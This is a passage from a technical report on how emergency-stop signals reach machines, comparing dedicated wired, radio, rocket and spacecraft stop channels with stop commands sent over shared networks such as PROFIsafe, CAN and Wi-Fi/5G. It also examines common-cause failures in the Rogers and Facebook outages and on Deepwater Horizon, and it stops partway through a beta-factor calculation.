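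A break in a wired stop loop interrupts the current at once, but silence from a wireless handset could mean either that the operator is content or that the handset is broken. The handset therefore has to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the receiver has to stop the robot when the heartbeat disappears. A flat battery then stops the robot, which is safe but inconvenient. A handset drawing 50 milliamps would empty a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery in 20 hours, even if nobody pressed the button. More handsets also mean more false stops. If each one loses contact once in 100 hours and any loss stops the robot, five handsets will stop it about every 20 hours.

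A separate stop radio avoids the robot's network but may still use the same frequencies. Many XBee modules use the 2.4-gigahertz band, as does much Wi-Fi. Suppose the robot's Wi-Fi antenna is 20 centimetres from the stop receiver and the operator is 50 metres away. With equal transmitting power in open space, the Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver about 62,500 times stronger than the stop signal, because strength falls with the square of distance. Filters and different frequencies help, which is one reason to use another band. The rescue robot Athena uses LoRa, which usually operates below 1 gigahertz, but the robot's two faster stop protocols still use 2.4 gigahertz.

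### Flight termination on rockets and drones

A rocket that leaves its planned course can threaten a populated area within seconds. Range safety officers, who work for the launch site, not the rocket's owner, can end the flight with a flight termination system. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the rules for these systems at US test ranges. Depending on the vehicle, the system shuts valves, breaks open the propellant tanks or splits the casing of a solid motor, and it must do so without detonating the propellant.

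The command starts at a console on the ground. Kratos' *Flight Termination System*, a datasheet for the ground equipment, describes redundant transmitters that produce a 1,000-watt signal and can feed two antennas, and a separate receiver that checks their output. US ranges commonly use 421, 425 or 428 megahertz for these commands. On the rocket, a dedicated receiver picks up the signal and passes it to the devices that arm and fire the charges, bypassing the flight computer. Newer receivers, such as Honeywell's *EFTR80-1*, also decrypt the command to protect against forgeries.

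The ground half of the channel can still depend on a network. Operators of the Kratos equipment can send a command from its front panel or from a remote console over an Ethernet link. If that link also carried ordinary range traffic, it would be the most exposed part of the channel.

Losing power does not ordinarily trigger a rocket's termination system. The receiver needs electricity to detect the command, and the firing circuit needs it to set off a charge, so a dead battery or a broken cable disables that half of the system. Systems are built this way because termination cannot be undone, and a loose connector that set off the charges on the launch pad could kill people. Some systems do add a fail-safe that ends the flight if power or a heartbeat signal is lost.

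Because most of these systems need power to act, the standard relies on duplication. Each redundant half has its own battery, cables and connectors, though passive parts such as antennas are exempt. Designers are to mount the two halves as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the vehicle, and in different orientations where feasible. The system must work whatever else fails on the rocket. It may share connections needed for arming, engine shutdown or sending data to the telemetry system, but any other sharing needs specific approval.

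The required reliability is 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Proving this by firing complete systems would take 2,995 successes in a row, the point at which 0.999ⁿ first falls below 0.05, and no launch programme could run that many tests. The Range Commanders Council therefore treats the requirement as met if a system follows the design rules and passes the component tests and pre-flight checks, so the 0.999 figure is more a judgement about the rules than a measured success rate.

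Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination, during which a rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 500 metres. If the system contains software, its designers must also address a "random data" storm from any source that could overwhelm it. The drive controllers at Browns Ferry appear to have failed under a similar load.

Drones often lack room for two complete systems. A drone with an autopilot may have a single independent termination path and use its ordinary command link as the backup. The independent path has priority, and the command link must not be able to override or disable it. A drone without an autopilot must become unable to glide when it loses the control link, so that it falls inside an area already cleared of people.

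Launch operators are also moving the decision on board. An autonomous flight termination unit compares the vehicle's position, from satellite navigation or inertial sensors, with limits loaded before launch. This removes the delays from ground displays, the officer's reaction time and the radio command. A flood or a jammed uplink cannot prevent termination, because no command has to be sent. But the tracking sensors become part of the termination system and must survive the same failures, and corrupted limits could make the unit end a good flight or fail to end a bad one. A fully autonomous unit is also not an emergency stop in the sense used here, because no person triggers it.

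### Spacecraft commands that bypass the computer

Spacecraft operators need to be able to reset an on-board computer that has stopped responding, and an ordinary command cannot do this if that computer has to read it. The European space standards body, ECSS (2025), therefore requires a class of "essential telecommands" that work without any on-board software. Examples include switching a processor on or off, resetting it, disabling a watchdog and turning off a transmitter.

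These commands arrive over the same radio as the rest. A hardware circuit, the telecommand decoder, checks each incoming message. It passes ordinary commands to the computer and essential ones to the command pulse distribution unit, which sends an electrical pulse down one of its output wires. The message needs to specify little more than which wire to use and how long the pulse should last. ESA's *Pulsed Command Interfaces and High Power Command (HPC) interface* describes pulses strong enough to switch a relay directly, and outputs protected against short circuits and against failures that leave a high current flowing.

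Chip designers have tended to combine the two circuits. According to a decoder datasheet hosted by DatasheetQ, building the pulse unit into the chip makes this critical function more reliable than a separate chip would. ESA offers a similar combination as a reusable circuit design. The idea could also work on the ground. *Hardware-Command-Decoding ASIC* (1998), a technical brief, suggested a version for mobile robots.

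If an output wire breaks or the decoder loses power, no pulse arrives and nothing switches. As with rockets, the remedy is a second set of hardware. ECSS calls for independent, redundant decoders, and for mission-critical commands it requires alternative routes with no common nodes or paths. It also requires two separate actions, such as "arm" and "fire", for mission-critical functions, which guards against accidental activation but takes longer than a single press.

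The radio link is still shared, and its normal protocol can block a command. The spacecraft accepts ordinary frames only in numerical order, so one missing frame holds up all those behind it, and some errors lock the sequence until the ground resets it. Under the ECSS (2008) link standard, operators can set a flag that exempts a frame from the sequence check, and the spacecraft accepts such a frame even during a lockout. They use it mainly to recover a spacecraft in trouble. The standard calls this service "expedited", but the frame does not jump ahead of others already being transmitted, and the protocol does not resend it if it is lost.

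Confirmation takes a separate route for the same reason. A pulse command produces no acceptance report, since no software handles it, but ground control must still be able to verify the result from telemetry. ECSS also requires a small set of high-priority readings, including the computer's state, to be available whenever at least one transmitter is working. Hardware typically generates these readings, so they continue when the software has stopped.

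### What the designs have in common

All these channels carry very little data. A wired loop conveys a single fact, and the messages between Wen and Tan's two processors add up to 6.4 kilobits per second in each direction, about 0.15 percent of the farm robot's compressed video stream. A low data rate also extends a radio's range, because the signal fits in a narrower channel, which contains less background noise. A receiver on a 10-kilohertz channel picks up one two-thousandth as much noise as one on a 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel. In open space, with the same transmitting power and the same required signal-to-noise ratio, it can receive a signal from about 45 times as far away.

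Their logic is also simple, because each part that must work adds a chance of failure. If a channel needs ten parts to work and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, its reliability drops to about 0.999. The rocket standard therefore calls for as few parts as possible, and the spacecraft rules keep software out of essential commands.

The designs differ in whether the stop channel needs power to keep the machine running or to stop it. The factory loop and the robot receiver need power to keep the machine running (de-energise-to-stop), so most of their failures cause a stop. This works only if the machine is safe without power. Spacecraft pulse commands and most rocket systems need power to trigger a stop, because a false stop could destroy the vehicle or end the mission. A power failure could therefore disable the stop, so these systems need spare batteries, duplicate circuits and frequent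 checks. A designer who can use de-energise-to-stop gets much of the same protection from an inexpensive relay.

Each channel also acts as close as possible to the source of energy. Contactors interrupt the motor supply, and termination charges open the tank or motor casing. By contrast, a zero-speed command sent to a robot's planning software stops the robot only if the software, the motor controller and the link between them all work.

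### What a separate channel costs

Wiring costs rise with the size of the machine. A two-channel loop along a 100-metre production line needs about 400 metres of conductor, because each circuit runs out and back. Connecting many buttons in series saves cable and safety relays, but it can hide faults. If one contact in button A has failed closed, pressing A opens only one circuit, and the relay blocks a restart. If a worker then presses and releases a working button B, both circuits open and close correctly, and the relay may accept a reset even though button A is still faulty. Giving each button its own input avoids this but requires more cable.

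On vehicles, space and weight are the bigger constraints. The Range Commanders Council will consider designs without physically separate duplicates for small vehicles, case by case, which suggests that the duplicates may not fit. In open space, doubling a transmitter's reach takes four times the power. Athena's cheap handheld transmitter works over short distances, while a launch range needs kilowatt transmitters and steerable antennas.

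Upkeep can continue after all the other costs have ended. The rocket standard requires new qualification tests if a manufacturer moves production or pauses it for more than three years (generally one year for batteries). Components on reusable vehicles need recertification or replacement between flights. Factory loops and robot radios require far less upkeep, but someone still has to test the button occasionally by pressing it.

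The machine's ordinary work regularly tests the data path, but a dedicated stop channel may sit unused for months. If a channel develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 100 years on average and someone tests it once a year, the fault will have been present for half a year on average when the test finds it. The chance that the channel is broken at a random moment is then about 0.5 percent. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.04 percent, provided they exercise the whole channel, including the contactor or relay that cuts the power.

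## Can a stop command safely share the data network?

A fault in a dedicated stop channel can go unnoticed until the next test. When the stop function shares the data network, its route is checked many times a second, because the two ends exchange messages continuously and the machine stops if the messages cease. Many modern factories stop their machines this way, and the engineers who favour it see little reason to install a second set of wires.

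The *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, makes the case for sharing the network. The organisation, which maintains two common factory networks, says safety rules once prohibited software and networks in emergency stops, which had to use relays and their own wiring. In 1999 it released the first specification of PROFIsafe, a protocol that lets safety messages travel over the same cable as other data, and by 2016 companies had installed more than 5 million PROFIsafe devices. Sharing a cable saves wiring and makes production lines easier to rearrange. It can also make testing cheaper, because the controller can record which stop buttons workers have pressed during the year, so technicians need to test only the others.

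Reliability figures also support sharing the network. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop design with an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years. The estimate, which includes the PROFIsafe messages, puts the design in performance level e, the highest grade and one above the Chalmers prototype. The network replaces the wiring, but the design still cuts the power with two switches called contactors.

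### The black channel

PROFIsafe uses a black channel design, which treats the shared network as untrusted and puts all safety checks in the two end devices. Nobody has to prove that the switches, cables or radios in between are reliable. IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021), the standard for such protocols, lists the available checks, including sequence numbers, time limits, authentication of the connection and tests for damaged data. PROFIsafe uses those four. The table pairs them with the errors they catch, following PROFIBUS & PROFINET International and Control Design's *ProfiSafe*.

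| What goes wrong on the network | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| A message disappears | Sequence number and time-out |
| A message arrives twice | Sequence number |
| Messages arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number |
| A message arrives too late | Time-out |
| A message comes from, or reaches, the wrong device | Identity of sender and receiver |
| Some of the bits change on the way | Checksum |

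The sender and receiver each generate the same pseudorandom series of sequence numbers, starting from a value that depends on the identity of their connection. They include the current number when they calculate a 32-bit checksum, but never send the number over the network. An old, misdirected or damaged message therefore produces the wrong checksum, and the receiver rejects it.

A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly damaged message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the rate of dangerous failures below one per billion hours. That limit is 1 percent of the maximum rate allowed for a complete safety function at SIL 3, the safety level that PROFIsafe supports. To stay within it, only about four damaged messages an hour could reach the check. A very noisy link would soon exceed that number if the machine kept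 running, but a communication error puts the system into its safe state, and a person usually has to acknowledge the error before the system restarts.

### Why a flood stops the machine

In a black channel, each message carries the current state of the stop button. While nobody is pressing it, the messages mean "run". After someone presses it, the sender produces no more "run" messages, so the receiver gets either a "stop" or nothing valid. The receiver stops the machine in both cases, at the latest when the time-out expires.

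Suppose a sender transmits a "run" message, or heartbeat, every 100 milliseconds, and the machine stops after missing five in a row. The machine then stops within half a second of the last valid heartbeat, no matter how many packets are lost. In the earlier example of a tenfold overload, a single stop command had only a 10 percent chance of arriving. If heartbeats are lost at the same rate, five misses in a row take about 0.7 seconds on average, so the machine would probably stop before anyone reached the button.

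This argument holds only if the messages are recent when they arrive. A full one-megabyte buffer on a 5-megabit-per-second link delays each message by 1.6 seconds. If the queue grows slowly, the heartbeats still arrive about 100 milliseconds apart, in order and with none missing, but each is 1.6 seconds old. A receiver that checks only order and spacing would accept them, and a stop command would arrive 1.6 seconds late. Requiring a reply solves this. In PROFIsafe, the receiver acknowledges each message's number and the time limit covers the round trip, so a long queue in either direction triggers the time-out.

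The timer must also keep running during the flood. If it ran as an ordinary program on a processor as busy as Mogul and Ramakrishnan's router, it would never expire, and the motors would stay on. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that adding PROFIsafe to a standard device does not make it a safety device, because the protocol guards against network errors, not faults inside the device.

A recent trial leaves this point open. Ding and colleagues at Siemens had a Unitree G1 humanoid robot pick up and move a small cube in a 3-by-1.5-metre cell. A light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anyone who enters) and a stop button were connected to a safety controller, which sent PROFIsafe messages to the robot over Wi-Fi. There was no relay to cut the robot's power. The messages took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the time-out was at most 192 milliseconds.

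The researchers cut communication by switching off the Wi-Fi access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its wired link or halting the safety controller. They tried each method three times, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. (A humanoid without power falls over, which a later section covers.) The robot's own movement, not the network, accounted for most of the stopping time.

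All four methods cut off the safety messages completely, and none flooded the robot's computer with traffic. The program that receives these messages runs on that computer, under ordinary Linux, on hardware with no safety rating. The trial therefore shows that the robot stops when its link fails, but not that it would stop if traffic overwhelmed the computer.

### How long to wait

A machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre during half a second of silence, before it begins to brake. A shorter limit on silence reduces that distance but steeply increases the number of false stops.

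If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability p, a false stop after k misses requires one delivered heartbeat followed by k lost ones. The chance of that sequence starting at any given heartbeat is (1 − p)pᵏ, so the average interval between false stops is about

1/((1 − p)pᵏ) heartbeats

If the network loses 1 percent of heartbeats and the system stops after five misses in a row, a false stop happens about once every 10 billion heartbeats, or every 32 years at ten heartbeats a second. With 10 percent loss, it happens about once every 111,000 heartbeats, or just over three hours, which means about eight false stops a day.

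| Misses before stopping | Travel at 2 m/s before braking | False stops at 1% loss | False stops at 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 m | One every 28 hours | One every 2 minutes |
| 5 | 1.0 m | One every 32 years | One every 3 hours |
| 8 | 1.6 m | Practically none | One every 4 months |

More frequent heartbeats seem to improve both figures. With one every 20 milliseconds, 25 would fit into the same half-second, and at 10 percent loss the chance of losing all 25 is negligible. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes industrial handheld control panels that send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, and gives typical time limits below 30 milliseconds.

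But radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, which makes the 32-year figure far too optimistic. Suppose the average loss is still 1 percent, but half of all lost heartbeats are followed by another loss. Then one heartbeat in 200 starts a burst, and one burst in 16 lasts at least five heartbeats, so a false stop occurs every 3,200 heartbeats, or about every five minutes.

Sending heartbeats more often does not help with a burst, because the extra heartbeats fall into the same gap. The number of false stops depends on how often the link goes silent for longer than the time limit. One half-second gap a day is an average loss of only 0.0006 percent, yet it stops the machine every day. A designer therefore needs a record of the longest gaps, taken where the machine will work. Gaps often occur when a vehicle passes behind a steel press or moves from one access point to the next. Ding and colleagues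 avoided switching between access points by keeping their robot within range of a single one, but they have not yet measured the robot's rate of false stops.

A gap in communication can also stop more than one machine. In the car-door factory modelled in *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026), driverless vehicles send one another their positions over 5G to avoid collisions. A vehicle stops if it does not receive its neighbour's position within a set "survival time", so when one vehicle loses its connection, a neighbour with a working radio stops too.

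On the rescue robot Athena, the handset built by Fabian and colleagues transmits a change in the button's state at once, without waiting for the next heartbeat. The operator therefore gets a fast stop while the link works, and the longer time-out applies only if the link fails.

### Spot's check-ins

Boston Dynamics' robot Spot uses a heartbeat over its ordinary network connection. The user sends a configuration listing the devices that must stay in contact and a time limit for each. Each device then registers and starts checking in. According to Boston Dynamics, the motors can have power only while every listed device checks in on time and none requests a stop.

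Every reply from the robot contains a new number, called the challenge, and the device's next check-in must return that number with every bit inverted. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. This solves the problem of the slow queue, because a check-in delayed in a buffer answers an old challenge. A correct answer shows that a program is running and receiving current messages, but it does not identify who is running the program, because anyone can invert bits.

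A program can also keep sending its heartbeat after its operator has lost control of it. If the on-screen stop button freezes while the heartbeat continues in the background, Spot keeps walking. The heartbeat tests only the connection between the program and the robot, so it should depend on the button working or on a person holding the button.

In software version 3.2 and earlier, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up this service. Since version 3.3, users can run the robot with no listed devices. That could suit a robot that patrols beyond its network's range, but losing the link then no longer triggers a stop through this service.

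### Priority on a shared bus

A heartbeat makes a lost message safe, and priority makes the loss less likely. A well-understood example of priority is the Controller Area Network (CAN), a bus that connects the electronic units in most cars. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how it works. Each message begins with a unique number that is also its priority. When several units start to transmit at once, a 0 on the bus overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 and reads back a 0 drops out. The message with the lowest number continues undamaged, and the other units try again when the bus is free.

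Even a top-priority stop command must wait for any message already being sent to finish. A message with a standard identifier and s bytes of data takes up to 55 + 10s bits, so the longest, with 8 bytes, takes up to 135 bits, or 270 microseconds at 500 kilobits per second. A stop command with one byte of data then takes up to 130 microseconds to send. In the combined 400 microseconds, a machine moving at 2 metres per second travels less than a millimetre. A transmission error adds up to 62 microseconds plus the time to repeat the message.

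Lower-priority messages have weaker guarantees. Davis and colleagues found an error in the method car makers had used since the 1990s to calculate worst-case delays. In their example, three messages keep a slow bus 97 percent busy. The old method gave the third message a worst-case delay of 3 milliseconds, within its deadline of 3.25, but the true figure was 3.5. The error cannot affect the top-priority message, because no other message can overtake it, which is a good reason to give the stop command that priority.

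The stop command must also promptly leave the unit that sends it. Davis and colleagues note that some CAN chips do not always send their most urgent message first, so a stop command could wait inside the chip behind routine data.

A more serious danger is a faulty unit that transmits without pause, which engineers call a "babbling idiot". The stop command still waits no more than 270 microseconds if it has higher priority than the unit's messages, but it is never sent if they have higher priority. At 500 kilobits per second, about 3,700 full-length messages a second fill the bus.

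One remedy is a bus guardian, a separate device that controls when a unit may transmit. Broster and Burns compare several versions in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*. A guardian that only monitors the bus can shut down a faulty unit after it has sent a wrong message, while one that controls the unit's transmitter can block the message before it is sent. The guardian needs its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock would affect both devices. But two clocks drift apart, and synchronising them creates a new dependence between the guardian and the unit.

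The guardian also needs a schedule of when messages are due, which is difficult to set for a stop command that may come at any time. A heartbeat solves this by replacing the command with a message sent at regular intervals, and the machine stops when the messages no longer arrive. This also protects against a failure of the guardian, because a blocked bus delivers no heartbeats.

### Time slots and traffic policing

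Time-sensitive networking (TSN) is a set of additions to Ethernet that give urgent traffic more protection than a priority queue alone. The time-aware shaper, described in *P4-TAS* (2025), puts a gate on each of a switch port's eight queues and opens and closes the gates on a repeating schedule. If a switch reserves 50 microseconds of every millisecond for safety messages, those messages get 5 percent of the link's capacity however much other traffic is waiting. This requires the devices' clocks to be closely synchronised.

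Frame preemption shortens an urgent message's wait behind a long one. As *Performance Analysis for Deterministic System using Time Sensitive Network* (2024) explains, the switch pauses an ordinary frame, sends the urgent one and resumes. On a 100-megabit link, this cuts the longest wait behind an ordinary frame from 120 microseconds to roughly 10. The reduction matters for synchronising motors but hardly matters for an emergency stop, since a machine travelling at 2 metres per second moves only about a quarter of a millimetre in 120 microseconds.

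Policing protects a stop command better, because the switch discards messages that exceed a sender's allowance before they enter the queue. *Ultra-Low Latency (ULL) Networks* (2018) describes policing as a defence against faulty equipment and denial-of-service attacks, and it protects the receiving device as well as the link.

An allowance based only on data rate is not enough on a network with time slots. *Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic* (Eppler, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) shows that one surplus message can delay every later message when the schedule has exactly as many slots as messages. The surplus message takes the next slot and pushes each later message back by one, and the queue never clears because the schedule has no spare slot.

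Delays from repeated faults accumulate. With two slots per millisecond, a device that sends one surplus message a second would build up a queue of 1,000 messages in 17 minutes, provided the buffer could hold them. Each new message would then wait half a second. Messages would still arrive at the normal rate, so a simple heartbeat would not detect the delay, but one with a round-trip time limit would.

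In simulations by Eppler and colleagues, a single slightly late message led to losses on several links. Giving urgent traffic longer slots or leaving its gate open all the time reduced the problem. Switches can also discard any message that arrives outside its scheduled time, but when Eppler and colleagues wrote, IEC/IEEE 60802, the rules for using Time-Sensitive Networking in factories, made this optional. *Making Time-Sensitive Networking Deployable* (2026) cites a first edition of those rules dated June 2026. A buyer who wants a stop command to share such a network should check that its switches discard messages that arrive outside their scheduled time.

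### Measured delays over Wi-Fi and 5G

Wireless links now deliver stop commands fast enough for many machines. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) connected a stop button to a model production cell through a private 5G network and IO-Link Wireless, a short-range radio system for sensors. The signal went from the button to a controller and back to the cell in 66.8 milliseconds on average. More than 99 percent of signals took under 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds.

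The longest delays in each part of the route add up to a worst case of 149.6 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.3 metres in that time, so the researchers gave 0.3 metres as the minimum distance between a person and the moving parts. That distance assumes that nothing fails. The PROFIsafe method adds extra time in case one part fails at the worst moment, equal to the difference between that part's time limit and its normal worst delay. The equipment was also stationary, with a clear line of sight to an antenna about 7 metres away.

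Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, compared three networks with a safety protocol running. They measured 10,000 cycles for each setting in an office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby.

| Network | Mean delay without safety protocol | Mean delay with safety protocol and encryption | Longest delay with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 1.8 ms | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
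| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.2 ms | 5.5 ms | 77 ms |
| Private 5G | 15.4 ms | 30.9 ms | 59 ms |

Most of the added delay comes from the safety protocol's request and reply, which also guard against stale messages. Encryption adds almost no delay on Ethernet and Wi-Fi and about 4 milliseconds on 5G, but it makes messages longer. On the short-range sensor radio, adding the safety data reduced the number of devices per radio track from eight to four, and adding a code to authenticate each message reduced it to two.

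Wi-Fi was faster on average, but its longest delays were worse. With the safety protocol on, they were between 73 and 90 milliseconds, depending on the security setting, against 52 to 61 for 5G. Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G allows a shorter time limit with fewer false stops. The measurements suggest this, but 10,000 cycles are too few to establish a limit. Even if none of 10,000 messages exceeds a given delay, the true share that does could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At 20 messages a second, that would be about 500 late messages a day. The researchers have also left tests under heavy network load, such as a flood of traffic, for later.

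### Which machines can share

Fixed machinery on a wired network is the best candidate for a black channel because delays are short, long gaps are rare and the machine is usually safe when it stops. The main drawback is that a network failure, such as a ten-minute flood of traffic, can stop every connected machine, and workers may have to check and restart each one. With the hardwired loop, a network failure would not by itself trigger an emergency stop.

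The machine's speed is the limiting factor over radio. The remotely driven wheelchair travels 28 centimetres in half a second at its top speed of 2 km/h, while a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time before it starts to brake. The faster vehicle needs a much shorter time limit, which the radio link will exceed more often, causing more false stops. If each restart takes ten minutes, eight false stops a day take up 80 minutes, or 5.6 percent of the working time of a machine that runs around the clock.

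Priority alone suits a machine that would be dangerous if it stopped whenever its link failed. It causes no false stops, but it cannot deliver a command over a broken cable or past a faulty unit with higher priority, so the machine also needs a second route for the stop command. If a machine can safely stop whenever messages stop arriving, priority and policing work well with a heartbeat because they prevent false stops by keeping heartbeats arriving during a flood of traffic.

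A separate channel therefore mainly improves availability for machines that can safely stop when messages no longer arrive. Availability can still affect safety. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent false stops may tempt production staff to tamper with a safety function or remove it.

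## How independent is a separate channel in practice?

A separate stop channel is worth building only if it still works when the data path has failed. Two channels that look separate on a diagram may share a power supply, a cable route or a login server, so one event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It has happened at two large communications companies and on an oil rig, and each time people could not reach equipment they urgently needed to control.

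### A management network that ran on the core it managed

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic over a single core network. On 8 July 2022 that core failed, and more than 12 million customers lost service in a 26-hour outage. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the country's telecoms regulator (the CRTC), traces the failure to a flood of routing data.

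At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up the settings of the distribution routers, which feed the core, deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The distribution routers then sent the core routers far more internet routes than they could handle. Rogers had set no limit on how many routes a core router would accept, so the core routers ran out of memory and processing time and crashed within minutes.

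The change was the sixth step of a seven-step upgrade. Rogers had rated the first step high-risk, but its scoring method lowered the rating when earlier steps succeeded. By the sixth step the rating was low, and staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory first.

Engineers log in to distant routers over a management network. At Rogers, this network relied on the same core as customer traffic. When the core crashed, staff working remotely lost access to the management network, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Rogers had to send people to the routers. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and many could not phone one another because their phones used Rogers too. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company sent SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites.

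Finding the cause took about 14 hours. At first the engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to decide which one to undo, and technicians initially focused on the core routers when the mistake was in the distribution routers. As with Google's outage in 2019, nobody can tell how much time a working channel would have saved.

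Two details of the outage are relevant to the heartbeat designs described earlier. Many routers can undo a change automatically unless the engineer confirms it within a set time, which restores the old settings if the engineer has lost access. Rogers had not configured this, although Xona Partners considers it unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. Rogers' radio masts also kept transmitting while the core was down, so many phones stayed on its network instead of switching to a competitor's to call 9-1-1. The radio signal showed only that the mast was working, much as Spot's check-ins can continue after the operator's screen has frozen.

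Xona Partners advises all network operators to separate management from the data network "physically and logically". Physical separation gives the management network its own cables and routers. Logical separation gives it its own addresses, settings and routing, so that a mistake in the data network does not spread to it. Both are needed because a logically separate network on shared routers goes down when those routers crash, and a network with its own routers can still crash if it accepts too many routes from the data network.

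Rogers has since built a management network with its own core, and it has connected some sites through other companies. It also planned to spend C$261 million on separate cores for its mobile and fixed-line services. Xona Partners notes that this would prevent another total outage only if Rogers does not make the same harmful change to both cores at once. Rogers was also considering using each core as the other's backup. That could keep customers connected if one core failed, but the connection between the cores would need careful design because it could also spread a fault from one to the other.

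On 4 July 2025 Rogers told the regulator that it had fully implemented the recommended measures, according to the CRTC's *General Information*, the public file on the outage. In *Telecom*, published that December, Baggley (2025), an official at the regulator, recognised the company's progress and asked for another report because work on the core would continue in 2026. Rogers replied on 10 July 2026 that the measures were still effective. These are the company's own assurances, and only another core failure, or a test that imitates one, would show whether engineers can now get into the network during such a failure.

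### Out-of-band access that failed with the backbone

Rogers had no fully out-of-band route to its routers. Facebook had out-of-band access, but that access also failed when the company's services disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021. The outage lasted about six hours and affected some 3 billion users, though APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* repeats the user figure with some scepticism.

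Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the trouble had begun in its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

The loss of the backbone then made Facebook's Domain Name System (DNS) servers unreachable. These servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Each of Facebook's smaller sites was set to withdraw its DNS servers' routes from the internet if the servers could not contact the data centres. That rule is reasonable when one site has a bad connection and others can take over, but this time every site lost contact at once. They all withdrew their routes, which made the servers unreachable even though they were still running.

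Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the normal way because the networks were down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The out-of-band access was down too, and Facebook did not explain why. On a mailing list about outages, Metz (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, guessed that staff had expected to look up the out-of-band equipment through DNS and did not have its numerical addresses. That would fit the failure of the other tools, but nobody has confirmed it. The out-of-band links might equally have depended on the backbone.

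Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Staff elsewhere lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

Facebook judged the trade-off worthwhile because strong security helps every day and an outage like this should be rare. That argument is reasonable for a social network, which can wait a few hours for repairs, but much weaker for an emergency stop, which has failed if it is delayed by hours. A stop channel also needs strong protection against intruders, but authorised people must still be able to get access to it when the login servers and door systems are down.

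### Cables that the accident destroyed

On the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, the emergency itself cut the stop channel. The rig was finishing work on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when oil and gas escaped. Explosions and a fire killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves for sealing the well, stood on the seabed below. One of these valves, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and close the well.

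The crew could trigger the ram from the rig with the Emergency Disconnect System, which would then release the rig from the well. The command travelled through cables attached to the riser, the long pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. At the bottom were two control pods, one blue and one yellow, each with the electronics and valves to carry out the command. The pods were duplicates, but both depended on signals sent from the same rig along the same riser.

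Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the US Chemical Safety Board, supports the finding that the explosions and fire had already cut communication when the crew triggered the disconnect. The ram did not receive the command. Power was another weak point, because the rig's electricity failed during the first explosion or immediately after it, according to the *RMI DWH Investigation Report* by the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered.

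The designers included an automatic system, known as the deadman, to close the ram if electrical power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig were all lost together. As with a heartbeat signal, loss of contact was meant to trigger the stop. The deadman needed power to act, so each pod carried its own batteries, but both pods had hidden faults.

In the blue pod, a wiring error had drained the 27-volt battery, and the pod did nothing. In the yellow pod, the valve that started the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. One coil was wired in reverse, so the two would have worked against each other if both had received current. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) concludes that the valve probably opened because of another fault. A smaller battery had run down, which left one coil without current and allowed the other to open the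 valve.

The ram began to close but did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre between the blades. About 33 hours after the explosions, responders used a remotely operated vehicle to trigger another emergency function, but the oil kept flowing. All three functions (the crew's disconnect, the deadman and the one triggered by the vehicle) relied on the same ram, so a pipe in the wrong position could defeat them all, even though there were several ways to send the command.

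### The beta factor

Engineers can estimate how much protection a second channel loses when the two channels share some of their failures. The dangerous failures are those that would prevent a stop and that no automatic check detects. Suppose each channel has them at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 114 years. Every T = 8,760 hours (one year), someone runs a proof test to look for these failures and repairs any they find.

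At a time t after the test, the chance that a channel has failed is about λt. It rises steadily from zero to λT, so the average over the year is half of λT:

λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 = 0.0044

A single channel would therefore fail in about one emergency in 230. With two independent channels, each has failed by a time t after the test with a probability of about λt, so the chance that both have failed is λ²t². The average of t² over the year is T²/3, which gives

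λ²T²/3 = 0.000026

or about one emergency in 39,000. This is slightly more than 0.0044 squared, because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

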